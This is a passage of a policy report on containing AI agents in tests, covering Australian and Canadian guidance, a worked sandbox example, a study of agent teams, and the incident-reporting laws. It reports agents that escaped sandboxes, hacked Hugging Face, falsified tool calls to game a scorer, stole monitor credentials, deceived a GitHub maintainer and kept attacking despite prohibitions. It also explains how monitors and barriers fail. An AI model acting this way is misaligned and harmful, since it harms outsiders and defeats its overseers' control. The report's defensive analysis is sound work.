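*Securing AI testing environments* cautions against relying solely on prompts or built-in model safeguards. In September, ASD had said that developers cannot fix prompt injection and urged organisations to put controls in the harness, according to iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed*. An operator's instruction cannot reliably contain an agent if text planted by a stranger can override it.

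Instructions can fail without any attacker, too. Mythos 5 sometimes continued its attack in AISI's experiments after reading an outright prohibition.

Testers often switch off built-in safeguards during these tests. Those that remain, such as the model's training to respect limits, can change with every new version, so an organisation that relies on them would have to measure how often they fail again for each model.

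The warning is against relying solely on instructions, which are still useful. Explicit instructions made unsanctioned actions rarer in AISI's April study, and they take almost no effort to write. A prompt that lists the permitted targets also lets a monitor check the agent's actions against that list. Testers should write good instructions but build the environment to contain an agent that ignores them.

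### Canada's guidance and how to scale controls to risk

Researchers at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in the same city, wrote the Canadian guidance for the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute. The federal innovation department leads the safety institute, which draws on the National Research Council and the research organisation CIFAR.

The guidance covers how to keep agents from causing harm beyond their intended tasks. The University of Toronto describes it as a playbook that organisations can adapt to their own level of risk. It recommends restricting what agents can access and limiting the damage if something goes wrong, according to Kervin (2026), in *U of T and Vector researchers create AI agent containment guidelines*.

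Adapting controls to risk makes sense because strict containment is expensive. An agent that formats internal documents doesn't need as much isolation as one that writes working attacks. OpenAI similarly advises businesses to apply stronger controls as an agent's potential impact grows.

Risk depends on how likely an agent is to overstep its limits and how much harm it could do. Organisations usually know much less about the likelihood, since a few dozen clean runs prove little. They can more reliably find out which systems the agent's credentials give it access to, whether it can message outsiders, and whether staff can undo its changes. It is therefore safer to base controls mainly on the possible harm, and to treat a clean record as a weak reason to relax them.

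For instance, a company might let an agent read public web pages freely, require a sandbox and a restorable copy before it edits code, and keep it entirely offline if it is attacking a practice server with its safeguards off. In its separate guide for departments, the Government of Canada warns that risks increase when an agent has broad access to government systems or sensitive information without appropriate configuration.

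The weakness of a flexible playbook is that the organisation judges its own risk and may prefer the cheaper answer. It may also judge correctly at first but fail to notice when circumstances change, as happened at AISI with open internet access.

ASD addresses a narrow class of tests that it already considers high-risk, so it recommends specific steps. The Canadian researchers' playbook is for organisations with many kinds of agent, which first have to decide how much containment each one needs. A company could use the playbook to sort its agents and the Australian advice for any cyber tests it runs. Both start from limits on access, so their advice is unlikely to conflict.

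### A worked example: a coding agent that downloads software

Suppose a software company wants to know whether a coding agent can find and repair security flaws in its billing program. To prove a flaw is real, the agent has to attack a practice copy of the program, so the team switches off the model's cyber classifiers. The agent also has to install the open-source packages the program needs to run. The steps below follow ASD's key actions, but the details are only one way of carrying them out.

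The team starts its threat model by listing everything the agent can access and asking what else it could do with each item. A connection for downloading packages might also let the agent send data out. Installing a package can run a stranger's code. The practice copy might contain real customer records or a working password, and files left by one run might influence the next. The team ranks harm to outsiders first because it can't undo that harm itself. A team member also confirms that each task can be solved within its scope, and the team gives the agent a working way to give up.

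The next step is to set the agent's permissions. Each run has its own account because, as Canada's financial regulator, OSFI, points out in *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, shared or inherited credentials undermine accountability. The practice copy contains invented customers. The agent can change the copy but cannot access the original or any account that could publish software. Its credentials expire every hour, and the harness renews them only while the run is in good order.

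To limit network access, the team downloads the packages beforehand, checks them and puts them in a read-only store with no internet connection. The sandbox can reach only the store and the practice copy. A flaw in the store would at worst give the agent control of it, whereas OpenAI's package server was online, so a flaw there gave direct access to the internet. Each run gets its own copy, which keeps agents from leaving one another messages.

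This arrangement can delay runs, because nobody can predict every package the agent will need. If a package is missing, the agent files a request, and someone outside the sandbox fetches and checks the package. Ten requests at 15 minutes each would add two and a half hours to a run. The team can avoid most of the delay by doing trial runs with the classifiers on and stocking the store with the packages the agent requests.

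Before each run, a script tries to load an ordinary website and write to the store, and the run starts only if both attempts fail. The team also does what *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls containment testing, in which people take the role of the agent's model and try to break out of its limits. The team can close any hole the testers find, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the limits will hold, because the agent may be more skilled than the testers and can keep trying for longer.

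The team keeps the monitoring logs outside the sandbox, where the agent can't edit them. An alert goes off if the agent tries to reach any other address, write to the store or use a credential that isn't its own. Blocked attempts also trigger alerts, since they show that the agent is trying to get out of the sandbox. At least one monitor sees only the agent's actions and not its reasoning, because a model's explanation that everything is simulated has misled a monitor before.

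The team writes down its stop conditions in advance so that nobody has to argue about them during an incident. Any successful connection to the outside stops all the runs, and a blocked attempt pauses the run that made it. Less obvious trouble needs a cumulative limit, as in *RATION* (2026), a framework that tracks the risk an agent builds up over a task. In its main example, a user asks an agent to process a price quote request and send an acknowledgement to a particular person. The framework permits email only to that person and limits the total number of tool calls that write or execute something. When the agent follows a planted instruction and tries to email someone else, the monitor blocks the message, and the agent then finishes the task.

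That monitor is deterministic: it applies fixed rules to each proposed tool call, so the agent can't persuade it to make an exception. The limits come partly from records of earlier tasks. If the coding team has done 20 comparable trial runs and sets its limit at the highest number of calls in any of them, it should expect to interrupt about one normal run in 21. A somewhat higher limit would cause fewer interruptions. The team should pause and review a run that exceeds the limit rather than end it, because a hard task may legitimately take longer and stopping early would understate what the agent can do.

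Finally, the team rehearses the shutdown. On a night when only the on-call engineer is working, a colleague triggers a fake alert that an agent has reached the internet. The engineer has to stop every run, revoke the credentials, cut the network connection and save the logs, then find the person who can decide whether to warn outsiders. A colleague times each step. OpenAI took more than five and a half hours from its alert on 19 July until it began stopping the runs, and agents read hundreds of stored secrets in the meantime. The shutdown also has to work if the agent has taken over the monitoring tool, so the engineer should do one drill without that tool.

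After a real alert, the runs stay off until the team can explain what happened and has checked that the same route no longer works. Someone from outside the team approves the restart, because the team wants its results and may be too willing to believe it has fixed the problem.

### Which measures would have helped in the 2026 incidents

The following table applies ASD's advice to the three kinds of failure. The answers are judgments made with hindsight.

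| Measure | OpenAI: the barrier did not hold | Anthropic: there was no barrier | AISI: access was open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Could have shown that the package server was a way to the internet | Little help while everyone believed the machines were offline | Could have raised the question of what an agent might do on GitHub |
| Limited permissions and short-lived credentials | Separate read-only logins would have prevented the first message board | Little help, since the agents used outsiders' credentials | Little help, since the agent opened its own accounts |
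| Live monitoring | Could have caught the first outside connection | Could have exposed the open connection on first use | Could have held back the first message to a maintainer |
| Shutdown drill | Could have shortened the delay on 19 July | Could have exposed the broken quit command | Less to gain, since AISI stopped the runs within an hour |
| Learning from earlier incidents | Could have kept the test from resuming on 7 July | No help in January, when there was little to learn from | OpenAI's disclosure came four days before the first unsanctioned action |

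Live monitoring is the only measure that could have made a large difference in all three cases. But at OpenAI and Anthropic it would have limited the harm only after an agent had reached the internet, and each case had a more direct remedy. OpenAI needed a package store without an internet connection, and Anthropic needed someone to check that the machines were offline. CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* reported that AISI emphasised that no agent had escaped from its sandbox, so the remedy there was to restrict what agents could do on the sites they were allowed to visit.

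Controlling credentials does less to contain agents than its prominence in official guidance might suggest. Tighter control would have slowed OpenAI's agents inside the company's network, but most of the damage to outsiders involved access that the testers had not issued and could not revoke.

### The objection that containment is not control

On 3 December the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, published a criticism of the whole approach, *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026). Verma writes that AI labs moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer's incidents, but that people's ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what models can do. Verma argues that both containment and control depend on being able to see what the systems are doing.

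The incidents support the point about detection. AISI took three days to notice that its agents were acting against outsiders, and Anthropic took about seven months to discover its earliest case. Better logs won't necessarily solve this, since some of OpenAI's agents falsified their tool calls.

Containment does not depend on better detection. A sandbox with no internet connection blocks an agent's message to a stranger whether or not anyone is watching, and whether the agent is malicious, confused or following a planted instruction. Anthropic makes this argument in an account of its own products. Users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention the more requests they saw. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that people approve dangerous ones. But if users approved dangerous requests at the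 same rate, they would approve ten in a row about 48% of the time (0.93^10).

Anthropic also notes that any probabilistic defence will sometimes fail, so it puts much of its effort into limiting what the agent can do, using sandboxes, virtual machines and controls on outgoing traffic. OpenAI likewise advises businesses to use controls that "remain effective when agents are mistaken or misaligned".

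The argument is strongest for harm that nobody can undo. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) compares three ways of containing an agent: reviewing its actions, making them reversible and preventing them. In its mathematical model, only prevention lowers the worst-case loss when the harm is irreversible. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup, but once an agent has sent private records to a stranger, neither a quick review nor a backup will get them back. The paper also treats monitors as imperfect, intermittent observers of an agent's risk, which nobody can measure directly. That is close to Verma's premise, but it leads to a stronger case for prevention.

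Strict containment also makes detection easier. In a test with open internet access, a monitor has to distinguish a harmful visit to GitHub from many harmless ones. If the sandbox should never connect to the outside, a single outgoing connection is enough to raise an alarm, and nobody has to work out what the agent intended.

Verma's objection still applies where containment has to be loose. A purchasing agent has to write to suppliers, for example, and network rules can't distinguish a sensible order from a foolish one. Barriers can also have unknown flaws, as OpenAI's did, and then only detection will reveal that an agent has escaped. A sandbox also doesn't show how an agent would behave outside it, which a company needs to know before deploying the agent. Testers can reasonably rely on containment now for dangerous tests that they can run offline, but for agents in everyday use, better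 detection seems at least as urgent as better barriers.

### Responsibility within teams of agents

Barriers also last longer if agents try to get past them less often, and how often they try can change when they work together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigates why teams of agents can act less safely than a single agent running on the same model, and what would help.

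In the first task, agents built a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, but the budget allowed treatment for only 14, so the agents could not meet both goals. The researchers wanted to know which goal the agents would give up.

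In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents. The researchers repeated each set-up about 30 times on each of five Claude models. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for the older Opus 4.1.

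In the second task, agents built a news recommender that had to balance popularity against misinformation. Here Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. An organisation therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of the single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it missed sick patients, or to try to fix the problem once they had noticed it. Each agent was assigned its own part to write, and none was assigned to check whether the whole program was safe.

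Most of the obvious remedies did not reliably work. The researchers had agents review one another's code, gave the reviewers safety instructions, told every agent that it was personally responsible, and required agents to report concerns to the manager. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification for all the agents to read and made one of them the safety lead, with authority to change any file. The table shows how much each set-up improved on the ordinary team in the sepsis task, across the five models. It also shows how much of that improvement disappears when the comparison is limited to runs with the same record of testing, discovering harm and attempting a fix.

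| Set-up | More sepsis cases caught than by the ordinary team | Share explained by testing, discovery and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
| Group chat | 13 points | 74% |
| Safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Safety specification | 15 points | 6% |
| Specification and lead together | 32 points | 62% |

The improvement from group chat was not statistically significant. The safety lead seems to have helped by getting someone to check the finished program, and the specification by making each agent more cautious about its own part. This may be why the two worked best together.

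The explanation is plausible but not certain. Another Claude model labelled the agents' behaviour with access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels even though it had to support them with quotations. In the recommender task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. The combined remedy also helped in that task, though Opus 4.6 remained 8 points behind its single agent.

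The researchers found a similar pattern when agents wrote consulting proposals, some of them for ethically dubious clients. With Opus 4.1, an independent ethics lead raised the proposals' ethics scores above a single agent's, and adding a safety specification raised them further.

A company that runs teams of agents could easily try both measures. But a safety lead that can change any file conflicts with least privilege, and a planted instruction that reaches the lead could affect the whole project. The company could reduce this risk by letting the lead edit only a sandboxed copy, which a person checks before anyone uses it.

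The study covers only Claude models, and its tasks involved no hacking or attempts to leave a sandbox. It also measured success by how closely a team's behaviour matched a single agent's. That standard is useful when the single agent behaves well, but in AISI's test a single Mythos 5 agent took most of the unsanctioned actions.

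## What the law requires and how far organisations follow the guidance

Companies do not have to follow the Australian or Canadian guidance on containment. Binding laws on advanced AI existed by December 2026, but those in American states mainly address disasters that kill people or cost billions. It is much less clear how they apply to an agent that breaks into a stranger's database.

### Which documents are binding

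| Kind of document | Examples in December 2026 | What happens if an organisation ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | The five-country guidance of May, ASD's guidance on test environments, the Canadian playbook, the practices from NIST, NSA and CISA, IMDA's framework | Nothing directly |
| A developer's own commitments | OpenAI's plan of action, Anthropic's promise to publish regularly on its models' behaviour | Loss of trust, unless a law makes the commitment enforceable |
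| Contract terms | Anthropic's conditions for outside testing partners, OpenAI's terms for METR's investigation | The other party can end the arrangement or go to court |
| Binding law | California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act, joined on 1 January 2027 by New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Fines |

Some documents are hard to classify as either law or guidance. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is voluntary, but developers sign it to show that they comply with a binding law. In the United States, President Trump has laid out a safety framework under which AI companies regulate themselves. Companies were starting to adopt it in early October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

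Under SB 53, a large developer has to publish a safety framework and follow it. The commitments in that framework are legally binding, as METR's *Frontier AI regulations* explains, and each violation can cost up to $1 million. OpenAI's August plan would become binding in this way only if OpenAI wrote it into its framework. A cautious company therefore has a reason to promise less in its framework than in a blog post.

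### What the state laws require of developers

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Its heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to explain how the developer manages catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few kinds of conduct, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model evading its developer's control.

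The provision of SB 53 closest to containment requires a company's framework to cover the catastrophic risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. By default, the company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months. SB 53 can therefore apply to models that a company never releases, such as OpenAI's research model, but it does not require any particular test, sandbox or monitor. Developers describe their own approach, and the state can fine them if they do not follow it.

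New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, follows SB 53 closely, often word for word. It also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with the state, renew it every two years and help pay for the office that supervises them.

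Illinois went further with SB 315, which its governor signed on 7 July 2026. From 2028, every large developer must pay an independent third party for an annual compliance audit. Neither California nor New York has an equivalent duty, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a version from May, neither party may have a financial interest in the other, payment may not depend on the result, and the auditor gets access to unredacted documents. The developer can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

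Under that text, the auditor checks whether the developer has followed its framework and met its duties to publish. This is useful but limited, because a company could pass by following a weak framework exactly. The audit also doesn't cover the duty to report incidents, which is in a different part of the bill.

### What counts as an incident in the three states

The three states define a "critical safety incident" in the same way. A developer must report a death or injury caused by a loss of control over a model, or by someone stealing, altering or gaining unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces). It must also report harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, which most naturally means harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

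Deception is the only type of incident that is reportable without any injury or damage. It counts only if the model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it doesn't count.

California's definition was once broader. According to a California State Assembly analysis, late changes to SB 53 narrowed some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm". The law's whistleblower protections are still broader in some ways. Their definitions include the theft of model weights even if it only damages property, and extend to general-purpose models below the computing threshold. An employee responsible for these risks may therefore have legal protection when reporting something that the company does not have to report.

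### The European rules

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it, including with adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The developer must also reduce systemic risks, keep the model secure and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay".

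An incident is serious under the Act if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition still requires harm, but far less than the American one does.

The code of practice sets deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". Signatories have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They must also give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to their models. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) criticises the code for not specifying what "appropriate" means.

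| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Deadline for reporting | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident occurred | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | Two to 15 days under the code |
| If there is an imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
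| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Testing or audit | The developer describes its own approach | The developer describes its own approach | Annual independent audit from 2028 | Model evaluation, including adversarial testing |

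The American fines are small for companies of this size. A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer. A developer with revenue of €20 billion could face a European fine of €600 million. The EU Act, as adopted in 2024, let the European Commission start imposing such fines in August 2026.

### Whether the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable

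Of the three state laws, only California's was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The state said the hack did not meet the reporting threshold in that law, SB 53, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). LawAI, a legal research organisation, considered the same question under all three laws and found the answer "far from clear".

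The intrusion resembles the conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk because it was a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, by agents that had escaped their developer's control. But nobody reported an injury, and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so deception is the only remaining criterion that could apply.

Some of the agents' actions might qualify as deception. Some agents falsified their tool calls, though METR concluded that the false calls targeted the automatic scorer, not people. Later agents read the credentials for a monitoring tool, but stealing credentials is not obviously deception. California's answer therefore seems defensible, though a regulator could argue that agents able to corrupt the record of their own actions do increase catastrophic risk.

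OpenAI would not have been exempt from reporting the incident simply because it happened in an internal test. The duty to report covers all of a developer's frontier models, and California's reporting form must include a question about whether an incident involved internal use. The exception for evaluations applies only when the evaluation was designed to bring out the deception in question. ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, so the exception would probably not cover an agent that deceived OpenAI's monitors during it.

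The European rules probably would have required a report, because the intrusion was a serious cybersecurity breach and one of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a commercial product. The other was a research model, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research before release. If the research model had acted alone, the rules might not have required a report.

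### Whether the Anthropic and AISI incidents were reportable

Anthropic's agents harmed strangers more directly than OpenAI's did. They read private chats, deleted an account and published malicious software that 15 systems installed. The state laws would not have required a report, because the incidents caused no bodily injury or billion-dollar loss and Anthropic did not find that the agents had deceived it to get around its monitoring.

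The computing-power threshold could be a more basic obstacle. All three laws cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and California and Illinois only encourage developers to report incidents with models below that threshold. A developer would not have to report even a death caused by such a model. The lower European threshold would exclude fewer models.

In the AISI case, the tester was a government body that had not trained the models. The state laws require developers to report incidents, so AISI would not have had to. New York's law and the Illinois amendment also exclude government organisations from their definition of a "person". Anthropic and OpenAI would still have to report an incident involving their models, even if someone else was running them.

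The conduct of the Mythos 5 agent still wouldn't be reportable. The agent invented people to deceive a GitHub maintainer, but the state laws count only deception of the developer. It also tried and failed to plant malicious code. Under all three laws, an attempt to cause harm, however serious, is reportable only if it involves a kind of deception the law covers.

| | Three state laws | EU Act and code |
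|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Probably not, and California said no | Probably, because a commercial model took part |
| Anthropic's four incidents | No, because they involved no injury, billion-dollar loss or deception of the developer | Arguable for the break-ins by models that Anthropic released or meant to release |
| AISI and GitHub | No duty on AISI, and no qualifying incident for the developers | Unlikely, since the main attack failed |

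The European answers are less certain than the American ones because they depend on whether a breach was "serious" and on how far the Act applies when the victims are outside the EU.

### What the deadlines would have meant

If the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI cases had all been reportable, and each organisation had told the state on the day it told the public, OpenAI would have reported well within every deadline. It realised its role on 20 July and disclosed it the next day. Anthropic had identified three incidents by 24 July and published them on 30 July, which would have met California's 15-day deadline but missed the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois by three days. AISI took a week to publish, although it briefed the National Cyber Security Centre on the first day.

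When the reporting period starts matters at least as much as its length. In California, it starts when an incident is discovered. In New York, it can also start when a developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a company can't delay reporting by declining to draw that conclusion. OpenAI's responders knew on 27 June that agents were moving through its internal network. Under New York's wording, a regulator could ask whether the reporting period should have started then.

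Neither rule helps with an incident that nobody has noticed. One of Anthropic's agents broke into a stranger's machine in January, but the company didn't discover this until August. A developer that never searches its transcripts has no discovery to report from them. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer identifies incidents, but lets the developer decide how thoroughly to search.

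The FRONTIER Act, a proposal in Congress, would lower the threshold for reporting incidents. It would require reports within 72 hours, and three of its four triggers do not require any harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. These triggers would bring federal law closer to the definition of a control incident in voluntary guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA.

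### How California has acted against OpenAI

A hack can have legal consequences even if the law doesn't require anyone to report it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026 and then served it with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over information. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* links the subpoena to a series of incidents, not only the Hugging Face intrusion. According to Duball, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was also reportedly looking into OpenAI and other developers.

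Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The complaint blames the intrusion on the company's lack of safeguards, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the complaint also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how unsafe its products are, and that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the company's security practices. OpenAI may have good answers to these allegations. An accusation of misleading the public does not depend on whether 50 people were hurt, so it is a more practical way to respond to a hack of this size.

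In September, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its latest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the commitment is in OpenAI's framework and the group is right, California could also seek a fine on that basis, without having to show that anything went wrong.

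Hugging Face could not enforce these laws itself. Only the attorney general can seek the fines, and New York's law and the Illinois amendment both rule out a private right to sue. A victim would have to rely on other laws, such as those on negligence or computer crime.

### How far developers follow the guidance

Developers' promises are easier to find out about than their practices. California's legislature found in 2025 that the major companies had voluntarily adopted safety frameworks, but that their reporting was not consistent or sufficient across the industry. SB 53 was meant to fix this. The Midas Project's complaint suggests that what companies publish may still fall short of what they promise, though the complaint concerns one company and comes from a critic.

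The evidence on outside testing is better. Charnock and colleagues reviewed public evaluation reports and research on evaluators' access up to January 2026. Evaluators could usually query a model and read its answers but not examine its internal workings, and they often had only days to test it. Apollo Research and AISI, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Charnock and colleagues note some improvement in recent evaluations, with longer testing periods and access to chains of thought. They relied partly on expert discussions to classify practices and give no figure for the share of models that get adequate outside testing.

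The 2026 incidents are informal evidence that containment practice is poor. OpenAI let many runs share one login, against the principle of least privilege. None of the three organisations had live monitoring that stopped the first action against an outsider. Anthropic's command for quitting a test didn't work, a fault that a short trial would have shown. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists similar failures at Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot, whose model used an unintended internet connection to look up answers.

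These cases can't be used to estimate how common such faults are. They became known because something went wrong, so they would not include organisations with better containment. But Anthropic found its incidents only by searching old records, so developers that have not searched theirs may have had similar incidents.

The states keep incident reports confidential and publish only anonymous summaries. California's first summary is due from January 2027 and New York's from January 2028, while the Illinois amendment sets a deadline of January 2029. A summary with no incidents would be hard to interpret, because California has already decided that the largest known case fell below its threshold.

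### How far deployers follow it

The gap in evidence is wider for businesses that use agents. The state laws place no duty on companies that run purchased agents, such as banks, so these laws will not produce figures on how many of those companies limit an agent's permissions, monitor it, rehearse a shutdown or have an incident plan. The Illinois audits cover only large developers, so they will not provide these figures either.

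Most of what deployers have disclosed consists of individual examples. Dayos and GovTech, both in IMDA's framework, sort tasks by risk or confine agents to sandboxes, but IMDA was looking for good practice, so they may not be typical. Anthropic's figure on how often users approve permission requests covers a much broader group, but it measures behaviour in only one product and does not show whether the companies had also limited what the agent could access.

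A survey could easily overstate adoption, because a manager may truthfully answer that the company has a shutdown procedure when nobody has ever tried it. Researchers would learn more by asking when the last drill took place, how long it took to stop every agent and whether the agents' credentials still worked afterwards. An auditor could check the answers against logs. Similarly, a list of what each agent's account can do is better evidence of restricted permissions than a policy of least privilege.

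### Why adoption is difficult

Containing agents takes staff time, and so does letting outsiders check the containment. Charnock and colleagues name limited capacity and security as the two main obstacles to giving evaluators more access. Staff have to set up accounts, supervise visits and answer questions, often just before a release. An evaluator who can retrain a model or study its filters might also leak trade secrets or information that would help an attacker.

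One proposal sets out three levels of access for evaluators, to make access easier to negotiate. At the lowest level, evaluators can only query the model and get minimal information about it, which may be enough for a minor update. At the middle level, they also see some internal data, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, and receive substantial documentation. The highest level adds full access to the model's internals, including the ability to retrain it, and suits a large jump in capability or a release decision that depends on the evaluation. Companies can reduce the risk of granting access with temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and supervised reading rooms, which are routine in other industries.

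The proposal is mostly persuasive. METR's work at OpenAI shows the limits of weaker access, because METR could not question the model that had done most of the damage. But the proposal would not by itself have prevented the 2026 incidents. An evaluator with full access to a model still needs a sealed network to test it in, and Anthropic's problems began with a misunderstanding between a developer and its outside evaluator.

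Deployers are in a weaker position than evaluators. A company that buys an agent usually can't inspect the model or learn how it behaved in the developer's tests, yet the company has to decide how much freedom to give the agent. The developer doesn't know which databases a customer will connect. Each can reasonably expect the other to deal with part of the risk, so some of it may not be dealt with at all.

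The law does little to settle who is responsible for a model. New York explicitly lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. Under the Illinois amendment, if an unrelated company modifies a frontier model, the original developer is not the "frontier developer" of the modified version. The company that modified it takes on a frontier developer's duties only if it meets the law's definition, including the computing threshold. A business that uses little computing power to adapt a model might not meet that definition, and then nobody would have to report what the adapted model does.

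Contracts could fill some of these gaps. A buyer can require its supplier to give notice of model updates, share relevant test results and report incidents within a fixed time. Government departments have more influence because they can set the same terms for every supplier. Federal contracts could also widen the gaps, since SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government.

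Insurers could reward good practice by charging less to insure agents with tested shutdowns and narrow permissions. But they need records of past losses to set prices, and they can't get those from confidential incident reports. The Illinois audit reports may help them assess developers from 2028, but an insurer covering a small manufacturer's purchasing agent would still have to inspect the set-up or trust a questionnaire.

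### The case for binding rules

People an agent harms during a test have usually not agreed to take part. Neither Hugging Face nor the GitHub maintainer could choose how carefully OpenAI or AISI ran its tests. A company that saves money on containment keeps the savings, while strangers bear some of the risk. This is a common reason for regulating other dangerous activities.

LawAI points out that companies know much more than governments about AI and its risks, and may be reluctant to disclose serious failures. Mandatory reporting lets officials, and through them other developers, learn from one company's accident. In July, OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records within two days. If OpenAI had disclosed what its agents did in May, other organisations might have checked their tests before the summer.

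Some companies now want stronger laws. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, also links the request to the intrusion. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). They include testing, auditing and "embedded evaluators with employee-like access" (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

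Such requests deserve some suspicion, because large companies can afford compliance more easily than their smaller rivals. SB 53 partly offsets this advantage by applying its heavier duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A lower reporting threshold would also bring OpenAI more scrutiny, with no obvious benefit to the company.

### The case for voluntary guidance

Laws in this field go out of date quickly. Legislators used 10^26 operations to identify the most advanced models, but a developer that finds a more efficient training method could build an equally capable model with less. To keep its definitions current, SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates by January 2027 and every year after that, but the legislature still has to act on them. By contrast, ASD published new advice three days after OpenAI's disclosure and guidance on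 test environments within four months.

A rule that prescribed particular controls could also do harm. If a law had required an isolated network with an internal package server, OpenAI would have complied, and its agents would still have escaped. Guidance can tell testers to look for such weaknesses without prescribing a design. It can also reach organisations below any sensible legal threshold, including small companies that use agents in their daily work.

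Voluntary disclosure in 2026 gave the public more information than the state laws required. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all published long reports on incidents they did not have to disclose under those laws. Even a report under SB 53 would have needed only "a short and plain statement", which the public would not have seen. But Anthropic's first report left out the deleted account, and OpenAI went public only after Hugging Face had.

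*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench ineffective policies, but waiting may leave society exposed to serious risks. Its solution, like SB 53's, is to let companies design their own safety practices, require them to disclose the evidence and give public bodies the power to check it. This division of responsibility seems right for containment, because the duty to report a break-in need not change even though the best technical measures are still changing.

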